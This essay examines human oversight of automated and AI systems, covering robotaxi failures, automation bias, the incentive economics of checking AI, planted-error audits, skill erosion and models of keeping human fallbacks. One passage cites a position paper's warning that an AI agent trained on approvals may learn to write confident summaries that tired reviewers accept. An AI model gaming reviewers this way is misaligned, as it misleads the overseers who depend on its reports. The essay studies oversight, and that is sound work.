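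In other failures, the car carried on when it should have stopped. In 2026 a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling road block in California, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first rolling road block confused him, but he slowed down anyway because an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed. A person can infer that without knowing the name of the manoeuvre. Another Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

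### People who watch for mistakes

If the software does not refer a case, a supervisor might still catch the mistake. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. An adjuster who reads a list of rejected claims is likely to assume that the ones labeled as flood claims were labeled correctly.

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School (2022) suggested that better software makes this worse. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes how 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 résumés. Some had no help, and the others got recommendations from a system they knew was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application and did better than those with the 85% system, who more often took its recommendation without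 thinking, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel".

The result is weaker than its fame suggests. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's figures that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without help, 75.4% with the worse system and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two systems was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that included the recruiters' confidence. The descriptions the recruiters read also differed in several small ways, so it is hard to know what caused the effect. Collins also raises a problem for supporters of human supervision, which is that the better system alone would have scored 85%, so the recruiters who used it lost about eleven points by overruling it.

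More recent studies disagree about whether people more often rely on AI too much or too little. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, conclude that people systematically rely too much on AI advice, even when their own judgement would be better. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants relied on AI too little because they overrated their own knowledge. Participants also put in less effort when the model was confident, but this did little harm to their judgement.

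These experiments test people on ordinary cases, where overruling a good model usually makes things worse. On a new kind of case, overruling it may be the only way to get the right answer. The supervisor has to tell the two kinds apart, and experience may not teach her how. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan, which found that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. Mistakes also come more often in the laboratory. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could expect one every few résumés, whereas a supervisor at work may go weeks without seeing one.

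*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and keep asking for permission to continue. After enough harmless requests, people stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to describe what it will do. Adjusters at a referral desk can develop the same fatigue. In the insurer's normal year, 86% of referrals are ordinary claims, so an adjuster who approves whatever the model proposes will usually be right.

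Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could reinforce itself. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. They describe this loop as a possibility, in a position paper that reports no experiment of its own. They also argue that supervising erodes the skills it requires, which would matter even if every case arrived on time.

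The paper proposes several remedies. An adjuster could record her own decision before seeing the model's, so that the model's answer does not influence hers. The software could refuse to take a serious step, such as cancelling a policy, until she has verified specific facts. It could also group related actions so that she reviews them together and is interrupted less often. Her employer could rotate her between tasks and look for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Monitoring for these signs is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and staff who know about it could leave a file open for longer. Users may also dislike the safeguards that make them less reliant on the software.

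### The price of paying attention

Supervisors may have good reason not to check an AI system's work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes what the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an employer has to pay more to get somebody to check a system as it becomes more reliable.

A simplified version needs only three quantities. A careful check costs the worker c in time and effort, the system is wrong with probability p, and the employer pays a bonus b whenever the final decision is right. The employer cannot see whether the worker checks. If she does not, she still gets the bonus whenever the system is right, so she can expect (1 − p)b. If she checks and always finds the error, she gets b − c. Checking is worth her while only if

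b − c ≥ (1 − p)b, which means b ≥ c/p

If checking a decision takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and the system errs in 10% of cases, the bonus for a correct decision must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $100 if the error rate is 1%, and to $1,000 if it is 0.1%. The employer has to pay this bonus on every correct decision, and nearly all decisions are correct.

Suppose the system makes one error in every thousand cases, and each error costs the firm $5,000. Checking a case then saves the firm $5 on average for $1 of effort, so it is worth doing. But a bonus large enough to ensure that someone does the check would cost about $1,000 per case. The firm will sensibly decline to pay it, and its decisions will go out unchecked.

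In practice, people can check more or less carefully, and they will miss some errors. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, allow for this and still find that the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate, if pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of their own. If the employer can use any payment scheme based on accuracy, such as a large prize for a perfect month, they can prove only that the payment must grow at least with the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The problem may therefore be much less severe than the 1/p formula suggests, although the necessary payment still has no upper limit.

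These models also leave out some important reasons people check decisions at work. In the model by Yin and colleagues, pay cannot be negative, so the employer cannot fine workers, but a real employer can dismiss an adjuster who lets a disastrous decision through. Some people also check because they would be ashamed to reject a fair claim. Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention, but this is an assumption in the formula, not a result derived from it.

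According to Wharton, firms that face the paradox may delay using better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. The last option is brittle automation, which can result from rational decisions. The researchers prefer a system with predictable weaknesses. If the adjuster knows that the model gets half of all burst-pipe claims wrong, a $2 bonus is enough to make her check those. But this requires somebody to know the weakness in advance, which isn't possible for a new kind of case.

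### Planted errors, audits and safe stops

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on purpose in a small, random share of cases, and pay a bonus to a worker who corrects it. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however rare the real ones are. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and checking a case takes effort worth $1, a $20 bonus is enough to make checking worthwhile. The employer pays it on only one case in twenty, so it costs about $1 per case, compared with $1,000 under the simple accuracy bonus.

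Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors too, to test whether reviewers are still alert. A reviewer who misses several might need a break or more training. But the employer must know the right answer to each planted case, so the errors will be kinds somebody has already thought of. An adjuster who looks for planted arithmetic mistakes is paying attention and may then notice the burst main, but the bonus does not train her to look for it.

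Audits can find errors that nobody planted. An insurer could take a random sample of the claims its software settled alone and have adjusters decide them again independently. In the invented normal year, the software settled 94,250 claims alone, 200 of them unfamiliar, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two unfamiliar claims. In the year of the faulty brakes, a sample of the same size would contain about 50 if the system flagged 80% of unfamiliar claims, which should be hard to overlook, and about 208 if it flagged none. An audit is therefore poor at catching a single odd case but good at revealing that conditions have changed, even when the software refers few claims to people. Because an audit comes after the decision, it can lead an insurer to reopen a claim and pay it, but it would come too late to prevent a car's collision.

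The usual approach to irreversible decisions is to make the system stop safely and wait. If a Motional car encounters something it cannot interpret, it comes to a controlled stop and alerts a remote agent. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the company may send somebody in person. Stopping gives people more time, so a slow answer matters less. This works well when waiting does little harm, as when an insurer holds back a disputed payment for a day.

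The waiting caused the harm in San Francisco, because hundreds of stopped robotaxis can block ambulances, while a single one is only a nuisance. Robotaxis stopped in the city again, on a smaller scale, in November 2026, when heavy rain flooded some of the streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that stood in flooded intersections until the company suspended the service. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software after the incident in San Antonio, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. The company has had trouble both with cars that drive into water and with cars that stop in front of it.

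A safe stop also depends on the system recognizing that it should stop, and the car at the police road block did not. People learned about that case from videos that appeared online, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, as TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* reports. At an insurer, the owner of the sunken car can complain about the rejection, but that helps only if a person reads the complaint.

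## Whether people keep the skill to take over

Suppose the owner of the sunken car complains, and an adjuster reads the complaint while the insurer can still pay. She hasn't interpreted a flood exclusion in three years, because the software has settled nearly every flood claim in that time. According to the third premise, she still has the skill to interpret this one.

Some exceptions require little expertise. The volunteers who let a customer return a torn shirt were ordinary people recruited online. But an adjuster deciding whether a burst water main counts as a flood needs to know how courts have interpreted the word, what the water company is likely to admit, and why the policy excludes floods. Adjusters learn most of this by settling claims, and the software now settles most claims.

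### How automation removes the practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. The short paper draws on studies of plant operators and reports no new experiment.

The argument starts with the designer, who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Mostly he has to watch the system and take over if it fails. (Watching is hard in itself, partly because of automation bias.)

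Operators used to stay in practice by running the plant. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Timing and fine control fade without use, so after years of only watching the plant run, a formerly skilled operator may handle it like a beginner. He may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He also takes over only when something is wrong, when running the plant takes more skill than usual.

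Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they often use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom lessons without practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. Someone who must take over at once has no time for this.

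An insurance adjuster who settled flood claims for years may have forgotten how, and a refresher course would help her. A colleague who joined after the insurer adopted the software may never have learned, and needs months or years of real cases. A third adjuster may know the law but open the file on a sunken car unaware that eleven neighbours have claimed for the same burst main. That adjuster needs only an hour with that week's files.

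### Experienced people who practise less

Some of the most direct evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancerous. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software and counted only the examinations that doctors did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations.

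The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the examinations were not assigned at random, and according to the review, a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer-term trend could also explain the difference. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

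A trial in Norway then found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

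| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The adjusted estimate from Poland was a 31% fall, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a loss that large, but not against a smaller one. The two studies measured somewhat different things, however. The figures for the inexperienced doctors are less reliable because three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase and their mix of patients had changed.

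The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If this becomes a habit, doctors may search less thoroughly when they work without the software, and recover once they stop using it altogether. The experienced Norwegians had also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

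An adjuster who takes over an occasional claim is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. She works with the software every day, then has to handle a single file without it, with no time to readjust.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks the flight computer usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

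Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann (2016) found that manual flying skill suffers too. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. Neither study followed the same pilots over the years, so the differences could have other causes. The results from Casner and colleagues are more worrying for an adjuster, whose work is nearly all thinking.

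### An accounting firm that lost its software

In November 2016, researchers visited a Finnish firm to ask its accountants about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task the firm had handled for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstruct what happened from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm.

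The task was keeping the books on clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. A company writes off the cost of these over several years, and in Finland the amounts it reports for tax can differ from those in its accounts. If nobody keeps track of the difference, it grows every year and becomes hard to trace to its source. There is little official guidance on how to do this, so accountants learn mostly through practice.

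In 2008 the firm began using a program that did nearly all of this work. The accountants entered what each item had cost and how to write it off, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report that looked like the tax office's form. It could also display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that feature. The managers made one accountant responsible for briefing the others on changes in the law. Another accountant, called Amy in the study, recalled that she often stopped listening at these briefings because the program would handle any change.

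The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. Her colleague Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, saw no danger in depending on the program because it worked.

In 2015 the managers moved the firm to a single accounting system to simplify its software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The accountant who had kept up with the law disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the tax figures and the accounts, which the old program had done automatically. Amy had not known that anyone needed to do it.

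An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), adds that people planning the new system had discussed this function as a "luxury feature" and left it out. The accountants couldn't ask for it because they didn't know what the old program had been doing. Similarly, an adjuster whose software had always checked with the water company before applying a flood exclusion might not know to call the company herself.

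Sue had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had since forgotten much of it. Amy joined at about the same time as the program and never learned the manual method. Both produced correct reports for seven years, so the difference between them did not show.

To recover, the firm hired consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports. The accountants studied the tax rules, used old client files to work out how the program had made its calculations, and wrote manuals. The managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

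They recovered under fairly favourable conditions, since the mistakes were reversible and the program's supplier still employed people who understood the task. If every firm in an industry lets its staff forget how to do the task, the supplier's staff may be the last people who can do it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues observe that the supplier also gains bargaining power over customers who can no longer manage without it.

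They explain the decline as a loop. Relying on the program saved effort, and nothing went wrong, so the accountants saw less and less reason to practise. As they forgot more, the manual work became harder, which made the program even more attractive. The managers also saw good results, so they did not enforce training or test anybody's skill. There was no warning of the decline until the firm removed the program.

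This evidence comes from one firm's recollections, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after. When the researchers wrote their first paper, they had found only three people who had worked with both systems. The two papers also give different lengths of time for the firm's use of the program, seven years in one and over a decade in the other. Still, most companies would not let outsiders watch a failure like this, and the researchers came across it by accident.

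The firm may not have been wrong to let the skill go. Losing a skill is harmless when a tool makes it obsolete, as automatic gearboxes did with changing gear by hand. If the managers had kept the program, the accountants might never have needed the manual method. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks that complacency caught his team off guard. The argument about hard cases, however, requires both that the skill remains necessary and that people keep it despite automation.

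An employer cannot count on workers either to want automation or to resist it. The accountants pleaded with their managers to add the old automation to the new system, since it had taken over work they found tedious. But Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought skill mattered to such people partly for their status and partly because it let them know they could take over.

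### Where the next experts would come from

More of the staff will be in Amy's position as those who learned their trade before the software arrived retire. Two recent experiments show how beginners can finish a task with AI but learn less from doing it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools, some with an AI assistant and some without. InfoQ (2026) describes the 52 participants as mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for a year. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Anthropic, the company behind the research, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person would need to supervise a machine that writes it. The assistant did not save a significant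 amount of time.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ reports that participants who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and the more curious ones may have asked more questions and learned more anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure whether the slower learners would have caught up over a year on the job.

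The other experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), randomized how the AI behaved for pupils at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints without revealing the answer solved 127% more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of pupils who had practised without AI. The hints prevented the harm but did not raise test scores. Knowledge at Wharton adds that the pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how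 much they had learned, so they might not have noticed the problem.

These results fit those from Norway if what matters is whether learners still do the work themselves. The inexperienced doctors examined the whole bowel themselves while software highlighted parts of the picture, and they showed no significant loss of skill after it was removed. The programmers who did worst had let the AI do the task for them. A junior adjuster might learn much more from software that prompts her to explain why she wants to reject a claim than from software that rejects it for her.

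Outside experiments, some students seem to be doing less of the work themselves. FutureEd describes an analysis of the time students spent on mathematics problems from early 2023 to late 2025. Students can easily paste word problems into a chatbot, and the time they spent on each one fell by 31% in high schools and 27% in colleges, while time on graphing problems stayed about the same. The researchers think some students were spending only seconds on each word problem because AI was answering it.

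Beginners can miss out on even more practice if nobody hires them. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. If the gap reflects firms using AI for tasks they once gave to beginners, those firms are also losing their future experts.

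Remote work could produce a similar gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home. A beginner at home cannot overhear how a colleague deals with an awkward client, so a manager may prefer to hire somebody who needs less teaching. In the first version of their study, in 2025, the Stanford economists found that the pattern persisted when they left out jobs suited to remote work, which suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation. Remote work and AI can also reinforce each other, since a firm that struggles to train beginners remotely has more reason to give their work to software.

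Even a precise employment figure would not show what the remaining beginners are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock-formation gap". Data on AI use at work mostly record how people apply skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people form new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper claims that the available data could easily miss an erosion of learning across the economy, not that one is already happening.

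An organization may not notice for years that it is losing this skill. Suppose an insurer stops training new adjusters and a tenth of its experienced ones leave each year. After three years it has 73% of them, and after seven years 48%. If hard cases become rarer in the meantime, the smaller team may look adequate. But if a new adjuster needs five years of varied cases to become good at the work, an insurer that resumes training in the seventh year will not have new adjusters ready until the twelfth, when only 28% of the original team remain. Some of the remaining experienced adjusters will also have to teach the new ones.

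### Rules that require practice

An organization that foresees this loss of skill can set a *practice floor*, a rule that people must do or rehearse a task by hand a minimum number of times. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, then the employer must provide a simulator.

American nuclear regulations require reactor operators to stay in practice. Under section 55.53 of the federal rules, a licensed operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter to keep the licence active. An operator who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to the controls. Section 55.59 adds continuing training and an annual operating test. The shifts keep operators familiar with their own plant, and the tests can require them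 to handle faults they would rarely meet on shift.

The minimum requirement for airline pilots is simpler. Section 121.439 of the federal aviation regulations requires three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which pilots may do in an approved simulator. This guards against some of the decline in manual flying skill that Haslbeck and Hörmann found among long-haul pilots. It helps less with tracking the aircraft's position or recognizing a failed instrument, mental tasks that pilots struggled with in the study by Casner and colleagues, so pilots need other training for those.

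A regulator also has to know whether people are getting enough practice. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the airlines, could not determine how often pilots flew by hand. Pilots could meet the rule on landings while the agency knew little about the rest of their manual flying.

Minimum practice requirements seem most likely to last where someone outside the organization insists on them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that outside pressure, such as the professional standards society expects of a hospital, can outweigh an organization's complacency. The accounting firm had only its own policy, which it stopped enforcing once everything was going well. An insurer with no regulator requiring practice would have to keep its adjusters practising at its own expense, through years when the practice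 seemed to achieve nothing.

Keeping people in practice need not take an enormous amount of work. In the earlier example, each of the insurer's twelve adjusters was left with about 70 hard cases a year instead of 500. To bring them back to 500, the insurer would have to give them another 5,167 of its 100,000 claims, about one in nineteen of those the software could settle alone. If it chose these claims at random and hid the software's decisions from the adjusters, their work would also serve as an audit of the software.

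But nearly all of these claims would be ordinary. Handling them would keep an adjuster familiar with repair prices, local garages and policy wording, which she also needs for unusual claims, but she would seldom have to interpret an exclusion in circumstances its author never imagined. She may also rush through the exercise if she finds it pointless. Bainbridge noted that operators who had to log instrument readings could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

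The minimum practice needed to maintain a skill is not enough for beginners. Three landings may preserve the skill of a pilot who has made thousands, but they would not teach anyone to fly. To train juniors, the insurer would have to set aside enough claims of every kind for them to learn from, and ask an experienced adjuster to review their mistakes with them.

### Rehearsing for what nobody foresaw

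Training people for an emergency requires someone to think of it first. Bainbridge wrote that "unknown faults cannot be simulated". Even if engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave during it. She concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

One way to keep the skill is to practice on events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. An insurer could take an old dispute that surprised everybody at the time, remove the outcome and ask an adjuster who has not seen the case to decide it. She has to work out which facts matter and whom to call. She also gets some practice at recognizing that the usual rule does not fit, provided that the exercises arrive unannounced among her ordinary files.

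This may improve her chances with a truly new claim, but it is hard to know by how much. The skills studies cover faults and tasks that the researchers chose in advance, so they can't measure how well people handle something nobody had imagined. The accounting firm offers a little indirect evidence. Its accountants had never rehearsed losing their program, and they worked out a solution from tax law, old files and general accounting knowledge, but they needed about two years and the help of outside experts. Such general competence can be enough when a mistake is reversible and the deadline is far away.

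It is less likely to be enough for a pilot or a reactor operator, who may have minutes or seconds. Bainbridge recommended that people rehearse some responses until these become automatic, to buy time for thinking. If a failure would be too fast even for that, she wanted a machine to respond reliably. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

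She also objected to training operators to follow written instructions and then relying on them to use judgment. Instructions cannot cover every possibility, so an operator has to notice when they no longer apply. An adjuster trained only to judge when to approve the software's proposals has the same problem, because nobody has taught her what to do when a proposal makes no sense.

Operators get some of this training from the work itself when a system often needs help, because dealing with alarms throughout the day keeps them thinking about the process. As the system improves, alarms become rarer, and the employer has to replace the lost experience with exercises. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training the people who stand by.

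## When it pays an organization to keep a human fallback

Keeping people in practice costs an organization money every year, and the skill it preserves is useful mainly when the software fails. To stay in practice, the insurer's twelve adjusters would have to handle 5,167 extra claims a year, which is work for about ten people. If an adjuster costs $150,000 a year, the insurer would spend about $1.55 million annually on work its software could do for almost nothing.

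Suppose that an event like the faulty brakes happens once in ten years on average. The team then has to save the insurer at least $15.5 million each time to justify the expense. If the event happens once in fifty years, the team has to save $77.5 million. In general, if c is the annual cost of practice, p is the chance of such a failure in a given year, and V is what skilled people would save when it comes, keeping them pays only if

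p × V ≥ c

According to the fourth premise, organizations will find that keeping a human fallback pays. But p falls as the software improves, so the same people have to save more each time they step in to be worth what they cost.

The formula leaves out that skilled people may also be useful while the software works, that they may leave for another employer, and that someone other than the insurer may bear part of the loss. Several economic models from 2026 add these complications.

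### Better checks, weaker reserves

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider an organization that has to catch one kind of error, such as a wrong rejection by the insurer's claims model. The organization has three sources of evidence: what anybody could notice without special training, what skilled people notice, and what an automated checker reports. The total evidence is the sum of the three. Sometimes the checker stops working, and everybody knows when it does.

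People's skill fades by 15% per period. The organization can renew it by leaving them some routine work or by training them, but both cost money, and the new skill counts only from the next period. The organization knows all this and bears the full harm from every error it misses. It chooses whatever keeps the total cost of errors, practice and training lowest over the long run, so the results don't depend on careless or short-sighted managers.

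Gan and Gan then compare three organizations that differ only in how good their checkers are. In each, the checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Detected when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
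| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These values are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from a real organization, and a "period" has no fixed length, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. The organization with the best checker does best while the checker works and by far the worst when the checker fails. The organization starts rebuilding its skills at once and eventually nearly catches up, but interruptions in the simulation last only about eight periods on average.

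The reason lies in how much an extra unit of skill improves detection. Gan and Gan measure evidence by the square of d′, a standard index of how well somebody can tell errors from correct cases:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G

The 0.25 stands for what untrained people notice, K for skill, and G for the checker, which contributes nothing when it is down. If the organization accepts false alarms on 5% of correct cases, it detects a fraction Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

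With the weakest checker (G = 2.25), people without special skill detect about 47% of errors, and one unit of skill raises this to 59%. With the strongest (G = 16), they already detect 99.1%, and the same unit adds only a quarter of a percentage point. The unit adds 17 points if the checker is down, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so the organization gives that gain little weight. Averaged over both possibilities, a unit of skill improves the next period's detection by about 12 points with the weakest checker and by less than one point with the strongest, although practice costs the same in both cases.

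So the organization with the best checker has good reason to drop practice. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. But during interruptions alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organization. An insurer that judged itself by its yearly average would be pleased with the better checker, even though the owner of the sunken car would be worse off.

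This result depends on the checker replacing part of what people contribute. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by showing an experienced adjuster patterns that a beginner could not interpret. A better tool of this kind could give the insurer a reason to keep more skill. In the model, the checker and human skill can also reinforce each other if the organization tolerates a false-alarm rate below only about 2.3% and detects fewer than half of the errors.

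The model also assumes, too optimistically, that the organization always knows when its checker has failed. In a new situation, it may not know. If the software keeps confidently rejecting claims for the burst main, the insurer has no reason to start rebuilding.

### Harm to others and required minimums

An organization has even less reason to keep skilled people if others bear part of the harm. If the insurer wrongly rejects a batch of $4,000 claims and only three owners in ten manage to get their money, the insurer bears 30% of the loss and the other owners bear the rest. In the simulation with the intermediate checker, an organization in this position keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. An organization that bears less than about 3.4% of the harm never invests in skill.

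Courts and regulators can reduce this problem by making organizations pay for the damage they cause. But as the table shows, an organization that pays for all the harm can still be badly unprepared for a rare failure, because it weighs the harm by how likely the failure is. The people harmed may want protection when the failure happens, regardless of the long-run average.

A regulator could therefore require an organization to be able to detect at least half of the errors whenever its checker is down. Gan and Gan calculate what this rule would cost. With the two weaker checkers it adds nothing, since a fully responsible organization would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker it raises the organization's costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.203 it would pay with the intermediate checker, so the rule would not make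 the best checker a bad purchase.

An organization that bears only 30% of the harm would resist the rule more than an organization that bears all of it. With the best checker, the rule would raise its own costs by 0.190 per period, nearly twice the increase for the fully responsible organization. The organizations that most need such a rule would therefore also gain the most by evading it.

The length of failures matters as well as their frequency. Two checkers may both be down 20% of the time, one for scattered moments and the other for long stretches. Gan and Gan find that when failures come in long stretches, a first unit of skill is worth less while the checker works and more than twice as much once it has failed. New situations tend to last. A new kind of car, for example, stays on the road for years. An organization facing such situations therefore has little incentive to prepare beforehand,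 but a strong incentive once one has begun.

By then, retraining comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose that an organization needs one unit of skill throughout a failure, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts with exactly one unit, it has 0.9 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have a full unit in the fourth, it must start with

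1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The same arithmetic applies to staff. If the insurer needs twelve skilled adjusters at all times, loses a tenth of them each year and takes five years to train a new one, it must enter the emergency with more than eighteen. It needs fewer if some trainees are already partway through, if the emergency keeps people in practice, or if it ends within five years. A plan to start training people only once something goes wrong does not protect anyone whose case comes up before the training is finished.

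### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

A firm also has to choose which workers to keep in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a two-period model of a firm whose AI does better work than its employees but sometimes fails. The AI's capability is how good its output is when it works, and its reliability is how often it works. If the firm involves a worker in a task, it loses some output today because she is worse at the task than the AI. But she keeps up the skill she needs when the AI fails and she has to work alone. Wages in the model rise with skill.

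The simplest version assumes that workers cannot leave. The firm decides how skilled a fallback it wants and gives people just enough work to reach that level. It gives the most work to the least skilled workers, because they learn the most from it and remain cheap to employ. It lets its best workers get somewhat worse, since they will still be good enough. This saves money if the fallback work is routine. It would prepare the firm poorly for a case like the sunken car, where one excellent adjuster may be worth more than ten passable ones.

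The firm involves people less as the AI becomes more reliable, but not as it becomes more capable, because a worker's skill matters only when the AI is not running. In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker reduces the value of skill because people also contribute while the checker is working. An adjuster who reviews the software's decisions every day is in the position Gan and Gan describe, while one who only waits for referrals is closer to the worker in the other model.

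Reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, because the worker gets less practice from failures. In the model, the share of the work that she must take part in to stay at the same level is

γ / (φp + γ)

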